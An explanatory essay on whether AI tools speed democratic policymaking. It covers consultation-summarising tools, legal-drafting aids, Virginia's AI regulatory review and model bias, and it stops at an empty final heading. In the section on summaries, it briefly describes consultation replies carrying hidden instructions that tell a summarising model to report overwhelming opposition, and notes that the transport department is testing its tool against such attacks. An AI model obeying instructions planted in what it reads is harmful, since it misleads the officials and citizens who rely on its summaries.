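# AI in Democratic Policymaking: Whether It Speeds Up Compromise and What People Must Decide

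## How a democratic compromise is made, and where the time goes

Governments, parliaments and civic groups use artificial intelligence (AI) in the work that leads up to a law. Officials use it to summarise replies to public consultations, draft policy options and prepare bill text. Researchers have also built systems that propose wording to people who disagree. Supporters mainly hope AI will speed up policymaking, since democracies often take years to settle questions on which nearly everyone wants some change. Whether AI can shorten the process depends on what takes up that time.

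Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer trains a network of adjustable numbers on a very large body of text to predict the next word from the words before it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call a model at this stage a "next-word prediction machine". Further training gets it to follow instructions. It then writes a reply piece by piece, each time choosing from the continuations that its training has made likely. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The likely continuation often is, but where the training text was thin, it may be an invented statute number or a majority that no survey found. Readers can't rely on clumsy writing to warn them of poor thinking, as they often can with a human draft, because the model writes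 just as fluently and confidently when it is wrong. Developers reduce such errors by connecting models to documents and calculators, but have not eliminated them.

### From problem to law

In an invented city, the council is considering a congestion charge, a daily fee for driving into the centre. The Civic Party, which is strongest in the centre, holds 15 of the 30 seats and the Suburban Alliance holds the other 15. A tied vote leaves things as they are. Suburban drivers would pay most of the charge, and many have no usable bus. City-centre residents want less traffic, although some own cars. Bus users would get faster journeys, and more services if the council spends the revenue on buses, but they live all over the city and no organisation represents them.

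The work starts with consultation, when officials ask residents and businesses what is wrong and what they would accept. Officials then prepare policy options, such as a £5 charge at peak hours, a £10 charge all day, or more bus lanes and no charge, and state what each would do, what it would cost and who would lose. The parties bargain over the options. Once they have a deal, lawyers turn it into binding text, a job that parliaments give to specialists known as legislative counsel. The lawyers have to settle points that the politicians left open, such as whether a resident who moves a parked car across the street owes the charge. During scrutiny, committees and outside experts look for mistakes and unwanted effects. The council then votes, and if the charge passes, staff implement it by buying cameras, setting up payments and hearing appeals.

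Laws seldom pass through these steps once and in order. For example, an exemption that looks like a drafting detail is worth money to somebody, so a dispute over it can reopen the whole bargain. Deliberation, meaning discussion in which people give reasons and may change their minds, can happen at any point before the vote, or not at all.

### Compromise, consensus and counting votes

Suppose the consultation shows that nearly everyone finds the traffic too heavy. That is a consensus, a position that all or nearly all participants endorse as their own view, but it doesn't settle who pays. Gutmann and Thompson (2013), in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, describe a similar situation in American politics, where legislators agreed that the tax and health systems needed reform but disagreed on the provisions. They think that politicians waste effort looking for common ground. They defend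 what they call the classic compromise, in which each side gives up something valuable to its opponents because it still prefers the deal to no deal. The two sides still disagree, and the terms of the deal reflect their disagreement.

Gutmann and Thompson (2010) discuss the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 as one case. Democrats wanted to close loopholes for the wealthy and accepted a cut in the top tax rate from 50 to 28 percent. Republicans wanted lower rates and accepted the loss of $30 billion a year in deductions. Neither party would have written that law alone, and very little of it came from positions they already shared.

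Gutmann and Thompson judge a compromise by whether it improves on the status quo. They grant that some do not, and that compromises often reinforce the existing balance of power. It also matters who benefits. The two council parties could agree on a charge that suits them both but pay for the cameras by cutting evening buses, leaving the passengers who rely on them worse off.

A majority can decide by vote without consensus or compromise. With one more seat, the Civic Party could impose a £10 charge without conceding anything. Most compromises end in a vote, but the parties make the deal beforehand, and the vote makes it binding.

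### Veto players and the zone of agreement

Whether a compromise is possible depends first on who can block it. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The US Constitution makes the President, House and Senate veto players. Parties in a coalition government can also be veto players because the government needs their votes. In the invented city, both parties are veto players. The drivers, residents and bus users are not, so they have to influence policy through the parties, which want their votes.

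Each veto player accepts only outcomes it prefers to the status quo. The outcomes that all of them prefer form the zone of agreement, which Tsebelis calls the "winset of the status quo". Suppose the Civic Party insists on a charge of at least £4, because a smaller one would not reduce traffic enough to justify the cameras, and on spending at least 30 percent of the revenue on streets in the centre. The Suburban Alliance will accept a charge of up to £6 if at least half the revenue goes to suburban buses. If the money has only these two uses, the zone contains every charge from £4 to £6 with between 50 and 70 percent of the revenue going to suburban buses. Now suppose that drivers' protests lead the Alliance to lower its maximum to £3. The zone is then empty, and better wording cannot produce a deal. Either a party has to change what it will accept, or the parties have to bring another issue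 into the deal, such as parking fees.

The result also depends on who proposes first, because a party that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose the point in the zone it likes best. For the Civic Party that might be £6 with half the money going to the suburbs, and for the Alliance £4 with 70 percent going there. This power matters more when the zone is larger. Choosing a proposal's wording is therefore a political act, even when every version would pass and even if the person choosing has a machine write the draft.

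Adding veto players usually shrinks the zone, and so does distance between their aims. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, notes that a newcomer whose position lies between those of the existing veto players makes no difference, because the newcomer will also accept any deal that both extremes prefer to the status quo. He uses the European Union as an example of reducing the number of vetoes. Its member governments had for years decided by unanimity in practice, so each could stop a law. The Single European Act, signed in 1986 and in effect from July 1987, introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The governments also signed the Act because they wanted a single market, so the voting rule was not the only cause of the faster pace, but better drafting alone seems unlikely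 to have produced it.

### Three grounds for accepting a decision

The people who lose a political decision still have to live with it, which is a reason for a city to keep vetoes even if having fewer would speed up lawmaking. A decision has democratic legitimacy when citizens have reason to accept it even if they opposed it. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) separates two arguments for legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say, so the decision should come from the authentic preferences of the people it binds. Output legitimacy depends on whether the decision serves those people's common interest and deals with problems they could not solve on their own.

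Consent and effectiveness can conflict. Government by consensus has strong input legitimacy, because people who consented to a decision have little ground to complain about it. But Scharpf points out that when interests conflict, the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution. Majority rule gets more done, but it needs individual rights, independent courts and other safeguards against a majority that abuses its power.

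Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between citizens' demands and the finished policy. It depends on whether decision makers are accountable, citizens can get the information, organised groups have access, and the process is efficient. Needless delay therefore counts against a decision's legitimacy as well as its convenience. Schmidt does not think that a gain in one of the three kinds of legitimacy must come at the expense of the others.

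A suburban driver who loses the argument over the charge might accept it because elected councillors voted for it, because the hearings were open, or because the roads do clear. AI could affect each of these reasons differently. Tessler and colleagues are hopeful about AI in deliberation, but they concede that the opacity and unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output. Even an accurate AI summary of the drivers' objections might reduce the council's throughput legitimacy if no official could explain how the AI produced it.

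### The kidney rules

The revision of the US rules for allocating donated kidneys is a useful real case because the people involved left a dated record. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body responsible for the rules, dates the start of the review to 2003 in its *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, and the new rules took effect about eleven years later, on 4 December 2014. Tessler and colleagues, who open their paper with this case, incorrectly put its length at 20 years. That figure may be the age of the old system, which had been in place for over 20 years according to OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Policy Development*.

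The old rules ranked kidney patients mainly by time on the waiting list, which held 92,696 people in July 2012. As a result, a kidney that might have worked for decades could go to somebody with few years to live, while a young patient could get one that soon failed and then need another.

*Changing the Kidney Allocation System* (Formica, Friedewald and Aeder, 2016) describes how the kidney committee then spent three years modelling 30 sets of rules and arrived at a formula that ranked patients by the years of life each would gain from a transplant. An early version shared kidneys across the whole country, but the committee dropped that part after wide opposition. The rest met strong public opposition at a forum in St. Louis in January 2009. The formula was hard to explain, and older people and diabetics stood to lose badly. The researcher David Robinson recounts in Stanford HAI's *Evolution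 of an Algorithm* (2020) that one patient with an inherited kidney disease objected that they had kept their own kidneys working longer through careful habits and would get a lower place in the queue for it.

The committee then considered offering each kidney first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It published the idea in February 2011 with no announcement and little explanation, and some groups wrongly concluded that patients above a certain age would lose all access. By August it had also heard that the plan might breach the Age Discrimination Act. It settled on a narrower change, in which the best fifth of kidneys would go first to the fifth of adult patients with the longest expected survival, and waiting time would still decide most of the rest. Public comment ran from September to December 2012, the board approved the rules in June 2013, and they came into force a year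 and a half later.

The committee's own projections, which Formica and colleagues reprint, show what it was trading:

| Plan | Projected gain in life years, per year | Share of transplants going to patients over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years formula with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Life-years formula alone | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching alone | 14,044 | 45% |
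| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

The adopted plan's gain is about a quarter of the first plan's. No simulation could settle whether this was the right choice, because that depends on how much an older patient's chance of a transplant should count against a younger patient's extra years of life. *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys* (2014) projected that even under the adopted plan, patients aged 50 to 64 would receive 4.1 percent fewer transplants and those 65 and over would receive 2.7 percent fewer.

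The case differs from ordinary lawmaking because the board of an expert body made the decision, and none of its members had to defend the result in an election. Tactical obstruction would probably have been more common in a parliament dealing with the same question.

### Four causes of delay

The committee spent some of the eleven years learning what each rule would do, and ran more than 50 simulations in all. Better analysis can most plainly reduce this kind of delay, which comes from too little information, and the tools for kidney policy could have been better. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) write in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that policymakers' analytical tools have advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. An early legal check might also have saved a good part of two years, because the committee took up age matching in 2009 and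 had to abandon it after the objections of 2011. Clearer text would have spared the committee the false rumour about older patients, though not the real objections.

Too little staff capacity is a different problem. People may know exactly what to do but lack the staff or systems to do it. Over two decades, the old kidney rules had accumulated so many local exceptions that, according to Formica and colleagues, any meaningful adjustment would have required prohibitive spending on computer systems. In the invented city, two officials might have 4,000 consultation replies to read. Software that sorts replies or prepares first drafts can help them, but it does much less for the crew that has to install the cameras.

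Real conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. Older and younger patients wanted the same kidneys, and no analysis could give one kidney to both. Better text and analysis can help a little, by finding a deal that every party would accept but nobody had noticed, or by showing a party that it would lose less than it feared. They can also help negotiators assemble larger packages. Gutmann and Thompson cite the chairs of a US commission on the national debt, who found that members supported the proposal more readily as it grew tougher and more comprehensive, because each could see the others making sacrifices too. If there is still no deal that every party would accept, faster drafting only brings them to deadlock sooner.

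Some people also want the delay. Tsebelis observes that those who like the status quo will prefer a political system that changes slowly. Elections add another motive. Gutmann and Thompson argue that campaigning rewards politicians who stand firm and distrust their opponents, and they describe how opponents of the US health reform used the August 2009 congressional recess to mobilise opinion against it. Better analysis from AI may remove an excuse for delay without changing people's motives for it. AI could also help opponents produce objections and amendments in bulk.

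From outside, deliberate delay can look just like a lack of information. If the Suburban Alliance asks for one more traffic study, it may want the answer, or it may want to put off a decision until after the spring election. Before the study begins, the Civic Party could ask the Alliance which result would change its vote. If the Alliance can't name one, it probably isn't waiting for information.

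## Collecting and summarising what the public wants

In the invented city, two officials have to read 4,000 replies about the congestion charge and summarise them for 30 councillors, who will rely on that summary. An objection left out of it probably won't be raised in the negotiations. There are two main kinds of AI tool for this work. One has residents vote on each other's short statements, and the other uses a language model to sort and summarise what residents write in their own words.

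### Voting on statements

The best-known voting tool is Polis, open-source software from the Computational Democracy Project, a US nonprofit. An organiser poses an open question, such as what the city should do about traffic. Anyone can submit a short statement, and everyone else can agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to statements, which leaves little room for personal attacks.

The votes make a table with one row per person and one column per statement. Polis uses only these votes to group people with similar rows, then looks for statements that every group supports. Neither step needs a language model. One way to find such statements is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 900 of the city's voters form one group and 100 form another, and a £10 charge has the support of 90 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one. The charge has the support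 of 82 percent of all voters but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Later evening buses, with 70 percent support in each group, score 0.49 and rank higher. This method gives the small group as much weight as the large one, which a council might or might not want.

vTaiwan, a public participation programme that came out of Taiwan's Sunflower student movement, has used Polis on national questions about technology. Its organisers say that 80 percent of the 26 issues they took up led to government action. That would be an unusually direct effect on policy, although "action" is a loose term and it is hard to know what the government would have done without the votes.

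Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, used Polis in 2025 to ask residents what they wanted from the next 25 years of growth. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, says in Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* that an ordinary town hall meeting on such topics draws 23 people. Online, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes on about 4,000 ideas between 14 February and 17 March, according to Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025). Darshana Narayanan, who managed the project on the ground, says in Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* that reading so much text had always been a bottleneck for Polis. Google's Jigsaw unit therefore supplied Sensemaker, which used Google's Gemini model to sort the ideas into topics and summarise them. Innovation Engine, the local firm that produced the public report, told readers to verify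 the conclusions before basing decisions on them.

The average participant voted on about 130 ideas, and the average idea received about 260 votes. A high score therefore means that most of the few hundred people who saw an idea liked it. Gorman was pleased by the level of agreement, and says in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that redeveloping the riverfront got more than 80 percent positive feedback. Residents also agreed that the county needs more affordable housing, but they split over using rent regulation and taxes to get it, so they still have to reach a compromise on how to do it.

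Volunteers used the results in Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. Riverfront development appears in one of its nine priority initiatives, which are only recommendations. The volunteers combined the votes with their own discussions, so it is uncertain which initiatives they would have left out without the votes. The comprehensive plan, which will set land use policy, is due by the end of 2027, after another round of meetings and surveys, according to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). That deadline is more than two and a half years after the voting closed.

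### Sorting free text

Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute, analyses free-text replies. A language model splits each reply into separate claims. For example, a resident might write that £10 would ruin her shop but that she could live with £5 if the buses ran later, which makes two claims. The software groups similar claims into topics, and the model writes a description of each. Readers can open a topic to see the individual opinions behind it. Deger Turan and Colleen McKenzie of the institute present three applications, in citizen consultations, community organising and decentralised governance, according to IE University's *AI4Democracy Series 1*. The university credits such tools with helping leaders understand what people need, which is a weaker claim than saying that they change decisions.

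The British government's Incubator for AI built its tool, Consult, around the way officials already analyse consultations. They normally read a sample of replies, draw up a list of themes, and label every reply with the themes it contains. Consult draws up the list from all the replies, officials edit and approve it, and a language model does the labelling. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) examines the tool's first live use, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers needed a median of 23 seconds to check the labels on a reply. Approving the list of themes was much harder. Officials found each round as difficult as the last, and the evaluators concluded that this step would not scale. Scotland's public health minister, Jenni Minto, said in a UK government press release that the analysis would inform the next steps, but she did not name any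 decision it had changed.

Later in 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used Consult on a call for evidence that drew more than 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The commission's own experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. The government also says that Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but does not say that Consult changed the decision.

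The Department for Transport has a similar system, CAT, which had processed 200,000 responses by the time of the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The department estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation (around 15,000 responses). Its evidence covers savings and accuracy, but not whether using CAT changed any policy.

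The newest figures come from English planning authorities. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool cut the analysis of one set of responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes with a tool called PlanAI. Five more authorities then tried it and saved around 90 percent of the time, according to the housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026). However, the 16 minutes covers only one step, and some of the five authorities spent two to three weeks redacting responses, formatting data and repeating the analysis until they could use the output. The ministry gives no example of a plan that changed because of the summaries.

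### How accurate the labels are

Evaluators usually compare the AI's labels with a person's using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the AI's labels that the person also chose) and recall (the share of the person's labels that the AI found). If the person labels a reply "cost" and "poor buses" and the AI labels it only "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 / (1/1 + 1/0.5), or 0.67.

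The largest of these tests is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of Pathways to Work, a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The scores depend heavily on how the reviewers worked:

| Test | Reviewers saw the AI's labels first | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, Pathways to Work | Yes | 0.82 |
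| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| CAT, blind test | No | 0.75 |

Anchoring probably explains part of the gap between CAT's two scores, because reviewers tend not to change a label that looks plausible. The two tests also used mostly different questions, so anchoring may not explain all of it.

In the Pathways to Work test, two reviewers agreed with each other less (0.71) than a reviewer agreed with Consult (0.82). These figures don't support the Incubator for AI's conclusion that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because both reviewers started from Consult's labels and made their own changes. If each changed a different tenth of the labels, each would differ from Consult on a tenth and from the other reviewer on a fifth. The reviewers would then agree more with Consult than with each other, even if many of the labels neither of them changed were wrong.

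In the earlier step of finding themes, also tested blind, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that human researchers had found, or 75 percent. Half the themes it proposed matched none of theirs. Some of those may be real themes that the researchers missed or thought unimportant, and others may be made up. The department did not separate the two.

### What to ask, and whom

Anyone can recount votes, but a voter can only respond to a statement as written. The shopkeeper who would accept £5 if buses ran later has to hope that somebody proposes exactly that, or propose it herself. In free text she can state her condition directly, which is useful to the parties because it suggests a possible deal. The city could start with free text and then put the most common claims to a vote.

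It also has to decide who takes part. Innovation Engine stored no demographic data in Bowling Green, so nobody can check whether the 7,890 people who took part resembled the county's roughly 150,000 residents. A later project, We the People, recruited around 2,500 Americans at random, with five from every congressional district and a national sample that matched the country in age, race, party and education, as the pollster Scott Rasmussen explains in PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*. Only this kind of sample can support a claim that 60 percent of the city opposes the charge. An open consultation is better for finding a care worker whose night shift makes the charge unworkable. The Department for Transport advises its analysts to describe something as "a dominant view" rather than give an exact percentage, because people choose whether to respond to consultations.

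Councillors will probably ask for a single summary, which is quick to read, but a map showing which groups accept what is more useful for bargaining. Warren County's planners have taken a step towards this by reworking the Bowling Green votes into an index of where residents agree and disagree.

### How summaries go wrong

Summaries can easily lose rare objections. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could fold them into a vague category such as "community impact" or leave them out. Something like this happened in Scotland. Consult could mark a response "Other" if it gave a reason that was missing from the list of themes. It used the label 47 times, compared with 793 times for the reviewers. In about a third of the cases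 where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", which Consult had wrongly applied. Consult's errors were only part of the cause. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake, and they later found that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original long list before it was cut down. The Pathways to Work evaluation showed that the ranking of themes hardly changed after human review, but the evaluation left out every theme below 5 percent. Warning signs are a large number of responses with no theme, and theme names so broad that nobody could object to them.

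Organised groups can also outnumber all other respondents. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reported that 48,345 of its 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. These were real people with a real complaint about water companies, but the number partly reflects how many supporters the campaigns could reach. The commission published the campaign totals and analysed the template responses separately. Officials can test for this problem by removing the campaign responses and checking whether the ranking of themes changes.

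Summaries sometimes show support that nobody gave. CAT's users found cases where it "read too much between the lines" or got the sentiment of a response wrong, so an opponent could be counted as a supporter. Turan and McKenzie consider the merging of similar claims a bigger problem than the invention of new ones. For example, a model might merge "I support the charge" and "I support the charge if carers are exempt" into one claim with twice the support. Checking how sure the model is does not help much, because the department found that it assigned probabilities close to certainty to its labels even when reviewers thought the labels were wrong.

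Machine-written submissions could make all this worse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) lists floods of text among the dangers of language models for public debate. An opponent of the charge could generate a thousand objections in an afternoon, each in a different style, so a search for identical wording would miss them. Signs of this include a burst of replies within a few hours and the same argument in the same order under many names. But plenty of honest residents will use AI too. Sharoff hopes it will help migrants and people with intellectual disabilities to express themselves in the formal language that institutions expect. The council should therefore check whether a real resident stands behind a reply, even if a machine helped to write it. It could do this by checking addresses, though replies would then be less anonymous. A hostile reply might also contain hidden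 instructions for the model to report overwhelming opposition, and the Department for Transport is testing CAT against such attacks.

### A checking procedure

The city's officials could check their summary in five steps:

1. Before looking at the AI's output, both officials label the same random sample of replies by hand. Their disagreements show how much variation to expect between people.
2. They compare their labels with the AI's, looking separately at campaign replies and at replies from the suburbs and the centre.
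3. They trace each claim in the summary back to the comments behind it, and delete or correct any claim that the comments don't support, including one that has lost a condition.
4. They read every reply that the AI marked as having no theme or no reason.
5. They send the draft summary to the people who replied and give them a chance to correct it before the councillors see it, as Weinberg recommends.

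A small sample can miss concerns that few people raise. The Department for Transport's calculator suggests reading 120 responses out of 5,000 to be 95 percent sure of finding all of 15 themes, if each theme appears in at least 5 percent of responses. If only 20 of the city's 4,000 replies mention night-shift carers, a sample of 120 would miss all 20 more than half the time. To be 95 percent sure of finding one, the officials would have to read about 560 replies. CAT's users took an average of 160 minutes to review themes in 100 responses, so reading 560 would take one person about 15 hours. It may be quicker to ask the model for unusual objections and then telephone some of the people most likely to have them. Bus users would be a good place to start because they have no organisation to speak for them.

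### Tools or institutions

Weinberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026, thinks the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and that the remaining obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Public bodies lack staff who can judge the tools, and they buy from vendors under contracts they can't enforce. Election technology has international monitoring norms, but AI for public deliberation has almost none. The British government is more hopeful. It describes Consult as relief from basic administration and expects similar work across departments to save 75,000 days a year.

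Much of the evidence supports Weinberg. PlanAI gave the London borough of Greenwich wrong labels partly because the policies in its draft plan overlapped, which better software would not have fixed. Bowling Green collected its million votes within about a month and is still working on the policy. Some institutions are adapting, however. Greater Cambridge let people opt out of AI analysis, and officers read the replies of the roughly 5 percent who did. Transport for London now tells respondents in its *AI Public Disclosure Statement* that AI may analyse their answers after names and contact details are removed.

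Weinberg is less convincing on the tools themselves. In its blind test, CAT missed a quarter of the themes that people had found, which is a technical weakness, and Weinberg himself lists summaries that smooth over disagreement as a problem. He proposes that independent testers check whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human analysts do, and that governments refuse to use any tool that fails. The published British evaluations don't show whether the tools would pass, because the Pathways to Work ranking check excluded rare themes and CAT's blind test did not score them separately. A council could require an independent test of this kind before it signs a contract.

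## Drafting policy options and comparing them

Once the council in the invented city has a summary of its 4,000 replies, officials have to write the policy options. AI can help them look up what other cities did, suggest options, estimate their effects, and check whether they are legal and affordable. The options paper will shape what the parties later bargain over.

### Looking things up and estimating effects

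Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, describes language models that search and summarise large collections of law, find links to earlier acts and flag ambiguous wording. For the city, a model could collect the exemptions that other congestion charges grant. Officials would still have to open each source, because these models can make mistakes. Medaglia cites a system that the European Parliament set up to answer questions about its historical archives, which misidentified the first President of the European Commission.

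Estimating effects is harder. Medaglia mentions researchers who had a language model write scenarios about how a new European regulation might affect jobs, wellbeing and security. Such a scenario can help officials notice something they had overlooked, such as drivers parking just outside the charging zone and walking in, but the number of drivers who would do so has to come from a traffic model built on real counts. A language model can set up the runs and explain the results, but somebody has to check that the figures in the options paper match the traffic model's output.

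### Fitting an option to a rule

A group of US lawmakers has used AI to test options against a legal constraint called the Byrd Rule. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. A budget bill passed through a procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule requires its provisions to affect the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, an unelected official, judges whether they do.

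In 2025 the parliamentarian's rulings removed several Republican policies from a large tax bill. The Republican Study Committee, the main conservative caucus in the House, then developed an AI tool called the "Byrd Bot". In January 2026 it used the bot on a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The caucus trained the bot on thousands of documents about the Byrd rule, and House Budget Committee chairman Jodey Arrington told Deseret News (2026) that it would help them anticipate how to word a provision. Neither report gives an accuracy figure. The real test would be whether the parliamentarian allows provisions that the bot predicted would pass.

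Arrington concedes that a model can't fully capture "the human element". He also says the bot could help Republicans argue their case before the parliamentarian. That use is riskier because a party could present its own software's prediction as a neutral reading of the rule. The current parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, has angered both sides. Some Democrats wanted to fire or overrule her in 2021 after she ruled against a higher minimum wage, and Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) describes new pressure on her office in June 2026. Senate staff who would have to examine an AI-assisted bill may also have weaker tools. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that they can use chatbots but nothing more advanced.

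Fitting a policy to a rule can change the policy as well as its wording. House Republicans wanted voters in federal elections to show photo identification. According to Washington Examiner's *Clock ticks as House tries to push through third party-line budget bill*, Arrington said they would have to use incentive grants to satisfy the Byrd Rule, and admitted that grants were a less powerful policy tool. Arrington knew the policy would be weaker, but staff who ask an AI only for wording that satisfies a rule may weaken a policy without noticing.

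### What Virginia cut

Virginia used AI to look for possible cuts to existing rules. Governor Glenn Youngkin launched the review with an executive order in July 2025, and agencies had four weeks to report their planned changes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*. The contractor, Vulcan Technologies, put the state's regulations, statutes and case law into one database. Its AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, then matched regulations to the statutes they are based on. Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) gives the example of an agency that charges a $300 fine where the statute sets $200.

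Virginia's regulatory requirements fell by 35.7 percent over Youngkin's four-year programme, from 335,511 to 215,727, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026). The cut had already reached 26.8 percent when the AI review began, and the office does not say how much of the rest came from AI. More than 57,000 of the requirements were in outside documents that the regulations incorporated, and agencies had already stopped enforcing many of those documents.

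The AI's contribution is clearer for guidance documents, which explain regulations. Agencies cut the documents' total length by almost half, from 24 million words to 12 million, almost entirely by deleting whole documents. The AI had instead suggested shortening most documents by 10 to 50 percent, which interested many agencies, but they said they had run out of time. The office also found that the AI tended to raise false alarms when a regulation did not cite all the laws behind it.

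The size of the cut also depends on how the state counted. A requirement was anything that people "shall" or "must" do under a regulation. The housing department had 161,262 requirements, mostly in building and fire codes, and judged 98.5 percent of them critical to health, safety or welfare, so it based its reduction on cost savings instead. It estimated that its amendments saved $24,102 on a typical new house, divided that by the $93,870 that regulation adds to the cost of a home, and claimed a 25.7 percent reduction. The department's recorded total fell by 48,237 requirements, about two-fifths of the statewide cut, and most of that drop seems to come from this formula.

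Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded his order and all guidance on the AI pilot on 30 June 2026. Her order, *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026), still requires a review of every regulation every four years, but it drops the 25 percent reduction target and the requirement to use AI. Vulcan's database could probably have served her aims too, since software that finds rules to delete can also find regulations that fall short of what a statute requires. The two governors made different political choices about what to look for.

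### Options drawn from a debate

AI can also propose options that are missing from a bill. Koshy and Mordue (2025), in *Strengthening democracy*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the transcripts of the final debates on three Canadian bills. They asked it for the key theme of each debate, three conservative policies and three liberal ones, and compared the answers with the bills:

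| Bill | Suggested by the AI, absent from the bill | In the bill, missed by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Net-zero emissions | Required assessments of economic impact | The advisory body on net zero |
| Forced labour in supply chains | Support for victims, consumer education | The public registry of company reports |
| Online news | Direct funding for local journalism | The role of the regulator |

The AI identified what the speakers argued about but often missed who would carry out the law. One likely reason is that it read the speeches but not the bills, and politicians seldom spend a final debate on administrative details that nobody disputes. A model that reads only the city's consultation replies might likewise propose a charge with no office to hear appeals. Koshy and Mordue checked each suggestion against the transcript but did not ask human analysts to do the same task, so their study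 can't show whether the AI found more than a competent clerk would have.

Koshy and Mordue's instructions also shaped the result. They asked the AI for three conservative and three liberal policies, so it would probably have produced two opposing lists even for a much less divided debate. Yet they count its recommending both lighter and stricter regulation of online news as its greatest strength, because this reflects a deep division in the debate. On forced labour, the parties agreed on the aim but disagreed about whether to pass a weak law now or hold out for a stronger one. A list of conservative and liberal policies has no obvious place for that choice.

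### How the list limits the decision

In the invented city, both parties would accept any charge from £4 to £6 that gives suburban buses between 50 and 70 percent of the revenue. If the officials' list contains only charges of £3, £8 and £10, the council may conclude that no deal exists. If the only listed option that both parties would accept is £6 with 50 percent of the revenue going to suburban buses, the Civic Party gets the deal it would have chosen. The officials may not have intended either result.

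The estimated effect of an option also depends on the baseline, the situation with which officials compare it. Suppose 100,000 cars enter the centre each day, and analysts expect 110,000 by 2030 without a charge and 99,000 with one. The charge would cut traffic by 1 percent compared with today, or by 10 percent compared with 2030 without it. Both figures are correct, but opponents would probably quote the first and supporters the second.

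The ranking of options also depends on the criteria. A high charge with few exemptions may come first if the council ranks options by total time saved, but last if it ranks them by the largest loss to any low-paid worker, because of what the care worker on the night shift would lose. An official who asks a language model for "the best option" gets a ranking based on criteria that no councillor chose.

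### Political slant and writing help

The model may also favour one side. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. Some models refined with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. The survey *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (2024) also notes that models align more closely with people in rich Western democracies than with others. Developers have since replaced these models, and slant can change with each new version, so the city should test the model it uses. Officials could request the same analysis twice, naming first the Civic Party and then the Suburban Alliance as the charge's sponsor, and compare the answers.

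An AI writing assistant that favours one side can influence the person using it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant set to favour one side wrote posts that leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Because the bias was deliberate and the survey came straight after the writing, the effect of an ordinary assistant may be smaller or may fade. Still, an official who drafts options with AI every day gets far more exposure than those participants did. Councillors and officials can protect themselves to some extent by writing down their own aims before they read any AI-written text.

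### Simulated debates

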